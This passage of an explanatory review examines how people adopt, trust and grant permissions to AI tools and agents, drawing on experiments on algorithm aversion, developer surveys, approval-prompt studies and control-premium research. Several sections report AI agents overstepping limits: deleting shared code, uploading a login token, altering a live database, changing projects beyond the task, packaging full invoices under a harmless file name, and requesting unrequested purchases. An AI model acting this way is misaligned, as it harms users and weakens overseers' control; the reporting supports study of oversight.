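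In these experiments, the model, the warning about its errors and the rival were the same for everyone, so the difference must come from what people had to decide. One reason may be that adoption was all or nothing, so someone who wanted to give the model half of the weight had to give it all or none. But people who wanted to give it more than half should then choose the model, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Those with free use could also look at each forecast and ignore any that seemed absurd, whereas those who adopted the model had to accept forecasts they had not seen.

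The comparison is approximate. The distances are group averages, and they do not measure weight on advice, because people with free use did not record a first estimate. Some people may also have stayed close to the model's number because they saw it before thinking of their own. Even so, measuring only how closely people kept to the model's answers would have overestimated how many were ready to adopt it.

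### Letting people make small changes

Small changes to the terms of adoption had a large effect. In the same experiment on maths tests, 76% of the people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles adopted the model, as did 73% of those who could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts.

The researchers then tried tighter limits with 816 people. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% of those with a limit of five and 68% of those with a limit of two. People did not use all of the freedom they had, and those with a limit of two percentiles changed the forecasts by an average of 1.3. The forecasts were typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so changes that small can hardly have made the model much more useful. The result fits a preference for keeping some control.

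Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in confidence between the groups in these experiments. A company that measured trust by adoption would have concluded that letting people make small changes greatly increased their trust in the model. The confidence ratings suggest that people thought much the same of the model but preferred using it when they could make small changes.

Adoption also includes the decision to keep using a tool, which the researchers studied with 818 people. Everyone made ten forecasts with the model, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. In the first round, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. Most people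 in both groups chose a method that let them make changes.

People who had to use the model unchanged also became less satisfied after learning their results, although these were no worse than the others'. If staff in a trial have to accept a tool's output unchanged, they may therefore be less willing to keep the tool than its accuracy justifies.

### Rising use and conditional trust among developers

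People who choose a real tool have more to consider than a bonus. Software developers are useful to study because many have used AI tools for several years. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents to its annual survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that trust in the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025. The share with a positive view also fell, from over 70% to 60%. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) also described growing use and falling trust.

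Use of a tool can rise while trust in it falls. Developers who use a tool more will see more of its mistakes, as people did in the aversion experiments, but may still find that it saves time. Average trust among users can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 62 of 100 developers use AI and half of them trust it. If 17 sceptics then start using it, the share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 39% (31 of 79).

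The latest results seem to show a dramatic recovery. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), about 87% of respondents expressed some trust in AI output, and Stack Overflow compares this with 31% the year before. But the figures come from different sets of answers. The 2026 survey asked how much people trusted AI output in their work and offered these options:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
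|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusted AI only when they could easily check its output. Someone who accepts only what they can check may not be very vulnerable, so this answer does not necessarily show trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Without that answer, the share falls to 39%. These figures do not show whether trust rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

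Comparisons of use have a similar problem. Our World in Data notes that the Stack Overflow survey asked about AI tools in people's "development process" until 2025, and about AI tools or agents in their role at work in 2026. Respondents are also not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

Asking people when they trust AI is more useful for understanding adoption than asking whether they trust it, because people adopt a tool for particular kinds of cases and their answers show which kinds they have in mind. Developers, for example, report using AI much more for some tasks than for others. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. Among developers who work with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% to find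 and fix bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on.

A developer can check code in a familiar area before anyone uses it, while a mistake in a live system may do harm before anyone notices. A high acceptance rate for suggestions about familiar code would therefore be weak evidence that the same developer would use the tool on a live system. The survey does not show how much of the difference is due to trust, since some respondents may not work on live systems or may have employers who forbid using the tool on them.

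### When the employer decides

The survey reported by HR Dive suggested that employees often have little say in whether to adopt a tool. When an employer buys a tool and requires staff to use it, their use reflects the employer's decision. Usage could rise from 20% to 90% in a month without any change in how much staff trust the tool.

Staff decide how far to change their work around a tool. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) analyses this decision with a mathematical model of doctors in a health system. One example is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can reject it, use it only to save time on notes (partial adoption), or reorganise appointments around it so that the clinic can see more patients (genuine adoption). The wider benefit appears only if enough doctors reorganise, because a doctor cannot change the booking system alone.

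Once enough colleagues have reorganised, genuine adoption is better for a doctor than partial adoption if

share × B + direct benefit − disruption > benefit of partial use − cost of partial use

where B is the wider benefit and "share" is the fraction of it that the doctor expects to receive.

Suppose the wider benefit is worth 10 points. Genuine adoption has a direct benefit of 2 and a loss of 5 from disruption, while partial use has a benefit of 3 and a loss of 1. If doctors expect to receive 60% of the wider benefit, genuine adoption is worth 6 + 2 − 5 = 3 to them, compared with 2 for partial use. If they expect only 40%, it is worth 1, so they do better by using the scribe only for notes. A doctor who reorganises before the others receives almost none of the wider benefit, so genuine adoption is worth about −3 to that doctor. All of the doctors may then choose partial use, even though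 they would all be better off if everyone reorganised.

The scribe is equally accurate in both cases, which differ in whether doctors trust their employer to share the gains, for example by not simply adding more patients to their day. Doctors in both cases could accept every note the scribe writes, so a log of accepted notes would not show the difference. Ercole does not test the model with data, so the model shows how trust in an employer could limit adoption, but not how often it does.

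### From choosing a recommendation to acting on it

People can also decide to follow advice and then fail to do so. Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024), in *Whether to trust*, argue that common measures of reliance, including weight on advice and the percentage of recommendations that people follow, capture only intentions. A person who accepts advice to go to bed earlier still has to do it every night, whereas revising a forecast on a screen requires no further action.

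Frame and colleagues illustrated the difference in a three-month pilot with ten healthy adults who wanted to sleep better. Two systems ranked habit changes for each person. One used machine learning to estimate which habits most affected that person's sleep, and the other applied rules that sleep experts had approved. Participants saw both rankings, chose a few changes and tried to make them for a month.

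The researchers calculated

intention index = average machine-learning score of the chosen changes / average rules score of the chosen changes.

A value above 1 means the person relied more on the machine-learning system than on the rules when choosing. The follow-through index uses the same formula, but counts a change as zero in both averages if the person's behaviour in the last seven days was no better than before the trial.

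One participant chose changes that averaged 0.5 on machine learning and 2 on the rules, giving an intention index of 0.25. This person cut down on caffeine but never started the relaxation routine, the only choice the machine-learning system had recommended, so their follow-through index was 0. Another participant carried out all but one of their planned changes and went from an intention index of 1.1 to a follow-through index of 1.2. Overall, two people had an intention index above 1 and three had a follow-through index above 1.

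The pilot shows why a record of accepted recommendations can overstate what people go on to do. The follow-through index is less convincing as a measure of trust, because it can fall when a change is difficult, just as an acceptance rate can rise when checking is tedious. A relaxation routine takes time every evening, and someone may fail to keep it up while fully believing that it would help. One participant said, "I don't need a sleep coach; I need a life coach". The pilot also had only ten participants, too few to establish how often intentions and actions differ.

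Follow-through is the right measure, though, of whether a tool is in real use. In the pilot, scores for the changes people made tracked improvements in their sleep better than scores for the changes they planned. For machine learning, the scores for planned changes explained 58% of the variation in total sleep improvement, while the scores for changes made explained 76%.

### Choosing an advisor for new tasks

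People's preferences among answers they have read may not carry over to answers they have not read. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined this with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors, and chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

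The researchers used the questionnaire to design the advisors for each person. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

- The fully aligned advisor recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The decision-aligned advisor also recommended the party, but because it would be good for your reputation.
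- The reason-aligned advisor recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants most often wanted to ask the reason-aligned advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the fully aligned advisor and 29% for the decision-aligned advisor. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative. But participants never stated their own decisions, so some may have preferred the reason-aligned advisor because they agreed with its recommendation.

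In the next stage, which was closer to adoption, participants considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. Without seeing what any advisor would do, they could choose one of the three or none for each task. The reason-aligned advisor lost its lead as preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from it towards the fully aligned advisor (p = 0.001), and none of the three was clearly ahead. A company that had tested these advisors by asking whose replies people preferred would have had little reason to expect the same advisor to win when people chose one for new tasks.

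Participants chose none of the advisors in 12% of cases when the advisor would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The advising and acting roles involved the same six tasks, so differences in the tasks cannot explain the 26-point gap between them. The drafting role used other situations, which makes its figure harder to compare. All of the tasks were hypothetical, so participants did not face the consequences of their choices.

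## Granting an AI system access and permission to act

The decision to adopt a tool depends largely on how well it performs on average, but the decision to give it access also depends on the worst it could do. A tool that can only draft payments can at worst produce a bad draft. One that can read the firm's email could pass a customer's details to a stranger, and one that can use the firm's bank account could empty it.

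Access also affects when harm happens. A wrong answer does nothing until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages, can do harm before anyone checks its work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives examples from an internal log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Agents deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. Someone reviewing the log could have found the token mistake only after the agent had copied the token.

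### When the manager should keep the setting off

The office manager from the first section accepted nearly all of the payments tool's drafts but would not let it send money. Suppose that one draft in 100 is wrong, a wrong payment costs the firm 500 dollars, and reviewing a draft costs 1 dollar of the manager's time and catches 90% of errors. The expected costs per payment are

with review = c + p × (1 − d) × L

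without review = p × L

where

- c is the cost of reviewing a draft
- p is the chance that a draft is wrong
- d is the share of wrong drafts that the manager catches
- L is the loss from a wrong payment.

Each payment costs 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 500 = 1.50 dollars with review and 0.01 × 500 = 5 dollars without it. If the manager never rejects a correct draft, they accept 99.1% of drafts. So someone who accepts almost everything the tool produces is right to leave the setting off, which saves the firm 8,400 dollars a year on 2,400 payments.

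Review is worthwhile when its expected saving, p × d × L, is greater than its cost, c. Here the saving is 4.50 dollars and the cost is 1 dollar. If only one number changes at a time, as in the table, review stops being worthwhile when fewer than one draft in 450 is wrong, a wrong payment costs less than about 111 dollars, the manager catches less than 20% of errors, or a review costs more than 4.50 dollars.

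| Case | Drafts accepted | Cost with review | Cost without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 99.1% | $1.50 | $5.00 | Review |
| One draft in 1,000 is wrong | 99.91% | $1.05 | $0.50 | Let it send |
| A wrong payment costs $50 | 99.1% | $1.05 | $0.50 | Let it send |
| A review costs $6 | 99.1% | $6.50 | $5.00 | Let it send |
| The manager catches 10% of errors | 99.9% | $5.50 | $5.00 | Let it send |

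The manager accepts 99.1% of drafts in three of these cases, but should grant permission in only two of them. The acceptance rate is also almost the same when the tool is excellent (99.91%) as when the manager hardly looks at the drafts (99.9%). Giving the excellent tool permission to send saves money because its errors are rare. With the careless manager, the firm loses about 5 dollars per payment whether or not it grants permission, and would gain far more from better reviews.

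### Rare disasters and limits on access

Expected cost can also depend on an event so rare that nobody has seen it. The manager should allow the tool that makes one error in 1,000 drafts to send payments if those errors are the only risk. But suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that a forged invoice leads the tool to send 200,000 dollars to a criminal. This adds 2 dollars to the expected cost of each unreviewed payment, but only 20 cents to that of a reviewed one if the manager catches 90% of forgeries. The totals are then 2.50 dollars without review and 1.25 dollars with it, so the manager should keep the setting off.

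At 2,400 payments a year, the firm would expect such a draft about once in 42 years. A trial would almost certainly not reveal the danger, and such drafts would lower the acceptance rate by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. If losing 200,000 dollars would close the firm, the manager has reason to be more cautious than the expected cost alone would justify, because the firm would not survive to benefit from later savings.

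Limiting the permission can solve this problem without making the tool more accurate. If the bank blocks automatic payments above 5,000 dollars, the forgery risk adds at most 5 cents to the cost of an unreviewed payment. Letting the tool send payments without review then costs 55 cents per payment, compared with about 1.06 dollars with review. Once the bank sets the limit, the manager could grant permission without trusting the tool any more than before.

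Software practitioners seem to think about permission in a similar way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. The table shows what made them more willing to grant it.

| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent can only read | 98.1% |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
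| The access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| They trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |

These percentages show how many people consider each condition, but not how much weight they give it. Respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through social media, and may have had stronger views than most practitioners. About 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims".

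Interviewees also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but the agent changed others too. Narrower permission would have prevented this, but users can only choose from the settings a product offers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for letting users set permissions with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. A manager willing to allow payments of up to 100 dollars to known suppliers may have to choose between approving every payment and approving none.

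### One assistant, different permissions

People can give the same system very different permissions depending on the data involved. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request, participants decided whether the assistant could share a piece of data with an outside service, and whether it should ask again next time. They chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance.

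Participants' general trust in the assistant can't explain this gap, because the assistant was the same throughout. The services receiving the data varied, though, and people may have trusted some more than others. The type of data also mattered within a single area. When planning travel, participants let the assistant always share data with their calendar in 43.9% of decisions, but with their cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans, in only 17.8%.

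Participants also agreed to share a piece of data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed that a task needed it. Granting more access may therefore reflect a poorer understanding of the task rather than greater trust in the system. The requests were hypothetical, and Wu and colleagues first asked participants about privacy to make them more careful, so people may share more freely in daily life.

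### More permission and more interruptions

Records of real use show how people change the permissions they give an AI agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

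Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

These results do not fit a single trust score. Experienced users appear to trust the agent about twice as much if permission is the measure, but to distrust it almost twice as much if interruptions are. Anthropic suggests that users changed how they supervised the agent. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it.

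This explanation is plausible, but the shift to automatic approval is unlikely to account for the whole rise in interruptions. If both kinds of session had equally many turns and interruptions depended only on whether automatic approval was on, users would have had to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it to produce the rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that large seems unlikely, so users or their tasks probably differed in other ways.

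One possible difference is in who keeps using the product. The data on experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have stopped using Claude Code long before reaching that many. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always turn on automatic approval and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 leave, the share of users who turn it on rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

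Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting to suit a preference they already had. Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and had received enough help to continue alone in another 7%. A person can interrupt for either reason while trusting the agent to do what it was told.

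Convenience is another reason to grant permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how common this motive is among all users.

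Data from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models also suggests that the effort of approving actions affects how much people let agents do on their own. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the difference may not mean that people trust agents more with harder work.

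### What a routine approval measures

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic later reported a rate of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and inferred that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved refusal. Measuring attention requires knowing how often users refuse the requests they should refuse.

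Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what appeared to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In the payments case, review was worthwhile only if it caught at least 20% of errors. A manager who caught 13.6% would accept 99.86% of drafts, and the expected cost would be $5.32 with review and $5 without. That manager would look more trusting than the careful one, who accepted 99.1%, but only because they missed more errors.

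The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because nothing of theirs was at risk. Anthropic also used the results to argue for automatic checking of commands, which it was about to make the default. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline during a session. After fifty harmless requests, testers had some reason to expect the next to be harmless too, so they may have stopped reading partly because they had come to trust the agent.

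According to the same article, users rejected only 3% of requests to carry out individual actions, but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Users may reject a plan simply to improve it. Even so, the same agent's approval rate was 97% for actions and 61% for plans, so neither figure measures trust in the agent as a whole.

Whether a user approves an action also depends on what the permission prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

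Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval prompt. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
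| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw the organised version approved less than half as many unsafe requests as people who saw the short description. The difference between the last two versions was too uncertain to show that organising the facts helped. The fuller prompts also took about twice as long and led people to refuse more of the safe requests, which the payments calculation does not count.

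Volunteers in this study refused 45% of unsafe requests even when given the short description, far more than Anthropic's testers did. This may be partly because half of the requests were unsafe, which gave volunteers more reason to look for problems, and because each person judged only 12, which left less time to get tired of looking.

Defaults make records of permission even harder to interpret. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in a mode that uses an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. Users previously had to choose this mode, but someone using it now may just not have changed the setting.

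### Surveys of people and firms that withhold permission

Several surveys from 2026 found that many people use AI but are reluctant to let it handle money. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud prevention company. Of these, 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent.

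When SEON asked people what would increase their trust, half chose human support if something went wrong, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Both would reduce the loss from an error (L in the payments case) without making errors less frequent. A company might overlook that these people wanted a smaller loss if it assumed that they doubted the agent's accuracy.

The wording of a question can also change the result. Bacudo reports in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (2026) that 23% of 2,065 US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% said they would trust Visa to manage payments by AI agents. Visa paid for the survey and has an interest in the second answer. People may also have expected a card company to refund a mistaken payment, so their answers could differ even if they thought the AI would perform equally well in both cases.

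Large firms seem to draw a similar line. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a survey of 60 senior technology executives at US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Wholesale firms used AI for the most tasks, 35 of the 75 in the survey, yet all of them let agents look up information but not act on it, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. None fully allowed an agent to act on its own. With so few firms surveyed, a single answer could move an industry's figure by several percentage points.

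In two surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations that use autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead after automated tests, without human review, or were working to allow this within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share saying yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Both figures include organisations that were still working to allow such changes, although the headline describes the drop as a fall in trust. In August, only 32% already allowed them.

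VentureBeat surveyed different self-selected readers each month, 140 of them in August, so the fall may be partly due to who answered. But respondents also had good reason to be cautious, because 61% of organisations that tested agents or other AI features before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. Meanwhile, use of OpenAI's tools for testing AI systems rose from 31% to 59%, but a firm can use automated tests more and still refuse to let them decide what goes live.

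These surveys all record what people say, but people may decide differently when an agent asks for permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that recorded both, with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

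Of the 35, 31 chose "ask" for spending money. When the agent asked to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, 19 of those 31 approved it. The agent also asked to read recent bank transactions, and 15 of the 23 people who saw that request agreed. Overall, people who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while people who had set no rules and had to approve every action approved 40%.

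This comparison does not show that setting rules made people less careful, because the first group saw only requests for which they had chosen "ask", and Yan assigned some participants to that group without randomising. But a survey that recorded only the rules would have shown that nearly everyone wanted control over the agent's spending, without showing how often they would use that control to approve requests. The money was imaginary and the study took about 11 minutes, so people may be more careful with their own money.

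## Handing a decision to an AI or to another person

The people in Yan's experiment who asked for a say over an agent's spending may have wanted to make the decision themselves without expecting the agent to make it badly. An employer whose staff refuse to delegate to an AI system could easily mistake this wish to decide for distrust of the system.

Offering a capable human instead can help show whether someone refuses to hand a decision to an AI because they distrust AI or because they want to decide personally. They should accept the human if distrust of AI is their only reason, but refuse again if they want to make the decision themselves. Economists have run this comparison and have also tried to measure how much money people will give up to keep a decision.

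### Putting a price on control

A single offer to delegate shows only whether someone accepts it on those terms. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, propose using a menu of offers. In each row, the person chooses between deciding alone and ceding control to an algorithm. Only the money changes between rows, from a cost for ceding control at one end of the menu to a bonus at the other. The row in which the person switches to the algorithm shows about how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to give up the decision. Researchers usually carry out the person's choice from one randomly selected row, which gives people a reason to answer every row honestly.

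Suppose Hana has to make a forecast that pays 20 euros if it is right. She thinks her own forecast has a 60% chance of being right and the algorithm's has a 75% chance.

| Offer for ceding control | Expected earnings if she decides | Expected earnings if she cedes | Hana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays €4 | €12 | €11 | Decide |
| She pays €2 | €12 | €13 | Decide |
| No payment | €12 | €15 | Decide |
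| She receives €2 | €12 | €17 | Cede |
| She receives €4 | €12 | €19 | Cede |

Hana switches somewhere between 0 and 2 euros, so we can take 1 euro as her switching point. If she cared only about money, she would pay up to 3 euros for the algorithm's help, because it raises her expected earnings from 12 euros to 15. She instead wants about 1 euro to accept it, so control is worth about 4 euros to her. In general,

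price of control = switching payment + prize × (A − S)

where A is the person's estimate of the chance that the algorithm is right and S is their estimate of the chance that they are right themselves.

The second term is easy to forget, but it can change the price of control. Suppose Ivo makes the same choices as Hana and also thinks the algorithm is right 75% of the time, but believes that he is right 80% of the time. His price of control is 1 + 20 × (0.75 − 0.80) = 0 euros, so he would delegate to anything he considered better than himself. He and Hana trust the algorithm equally and both refuse the free offer, but she refuses because she values control and he refuses because he thinks he is more accurate. Researchers who use a menu therefore need to ask separately what people believe about their own accuracy and the algorithm's, or choose a task in which they can fix those beliefs.

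Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf used a task with measurable accuracy and compared people who learned how well the algorithm performed with people who did not. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm when ceding control cost more than trusting their own assessment, so what people expect of an algorithm does affect delegation. But even with the information, they used it less than they should have. Performance figures can correct people's estimate of the algorithm, but they don't change how people judge their own ability or how much they want to make the decision themselves.

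### Refusing the human as well

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, then added a human delegate. They ran two laboratory experiments in which participants' pay depended on their decisions. One was about hiring, which involves judging people, and the other about forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in the nature and number of the decisions. In both, the researchers separately measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent.

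Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may stem less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. They advise organisations to address concerns about control as well as trust if they want people to use algorithms.

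In a hypothetical study, the same 100 people are offered the chance to delegate a decision to an AI and to another person. All of them would earn more by delegating, but 40 refuse the AI and 50 refuse the person. A researcher who had offered only the AI might report that 40% of people distrust it, which is hard to believe given that more people refused the person. Differences in character between two groups can't explain the result, because the same people received both offers.

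The comparison provides stronger evidence against a special dislike of AI than for a love of autonomy. Some of the 40 might distrust both agents, and others might overrate themselves, as Ivo does, and so refuse any delegate. *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) studied delegation of hiring decisions in an online experiment. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experimental economics, reports that managers in the experiment often failed to delegate to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own recruitment skill. Feedback about their own errors made the managers delegate more, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not increase acceptance.

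Blame is another possible explanation, though probably a weaker one in a laboratory, where participants seldom have to justify their choices to a boss. It could matter a good deal at work. Irlenbusch describes research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of bad advice.

### The control premium

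Researchers have to know what people believe to separate a preference for control from overconfidence. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) asked participants for their beliefs before offering them a choice. The experiment did not involve AI, but a study of AI would also need to ask for beliefs before the choice.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure in detail. Each participant and their anonymous partner had different quizzes of ten logic questions.

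1. The participant saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that whoever had to answer it would get it right.
2. The participant then made ten choices between two bets. One paid 20 dollars if the participant later answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid 20 dollars if the partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed the participant's own earlier estimates but not the questions.
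3. Everyone took their quiz.

A participant who estimated 60% for their own question and 65% for the partner's would give up an expected $1 (5% of $20) by betting on themselves. Overconfidence cannot explain that choice, because the 60% estimate already includes any overconfidence.

The researchers also used payments to encourage honest estimates. For some participants, a computer drew a random percentage and compared it with their estimate for one question. When the estimate was higher, they won 20 dollars if the answer to that question was right. When the estimate was the same or lower, they instead got a lottery ticket with the random percentage as its chance of paying 20 dollars. Overstating their chances could make them miss a lottery with better odds, while understating them could leave them with a lottery that was less likely to pay than the answer was to be right.

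If participants had cared only about money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They actually did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control. The 2012 version reported that participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of choices, while people with accurate beliefs would have done so in 50%. It attributed about two thirds of that excess to overconfidence and one third to the desire for control.

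The price of control varied between participants in the 2012 version. It was most often zero, but more than a quarter of participants paid a positive price, and some preferred to bet on their partner even at a cost. We can therefore learn little from an average premium about why a particular employee refuses to delegate.

People also know less about a stranger than about themselves, so they might keep a decision to avoid the unknown rather than to have control. Owens and colleagues gave some participants more information, such as the partner's own confidence and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly, but found little evidence that this shrank the premium. Unease about an unfamiliar delegate, such as an AI, would be close to distrust, but it doesn't seem to explain the premium here.

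The average control premium was between $0.62 and $1.19. With a $20 prize, that equals a difference of about three to six percentage points in the chance of winning, which is too small to justify refusing an AI system that is 20 points more likely to be right than the person using it. The admissions forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment who chose themselves over the model gave up about 22% of the bonus they could have expected. An average control premium would explain only part of that. Owens and colleagues suspect that their method understates the premium, partly because participants could see their own probability estimates and may have been embarrassed to choose against them.

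Betting on oneself also differs from keeping a decision, since nobody in the quiz decided anything for their partner. Bartling, Fehr and Herz came closer to delegation in their 2014 study of decision rights, finding that people value the right to decide beyond the money it helps them earn. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites both papers as evidence that people keep control even at a material loss. It suggests that they may do so because they prefer authorship, meaning they want to have had a hand in the result. That would also fit Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that more people used a model when they could change its forecasts slightly.

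*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) tested large samples of the general population in nine countries for a preference for making one's own choices even when doing so brings no practical advantage. The preference was widespread and not limited to students in laboratories, but its strength differed sharply between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more. A company that compared delegation rates in two national offices might therefore mistake a difference in attitudes to autonomy for a difference in attitudes to its AI.

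*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, as did people who expected to save money. People who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. Many were happy for the agent to do most of the work as long as they kept some oversight or the final authority. These are associations in a survey of imagined situations, so they can't show what would change how much automation people want.

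### Trading control for better results

In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) varied control and results separately to see which mattered more. They report 841 participants in three experiments, but the samples they describe add up to 631.

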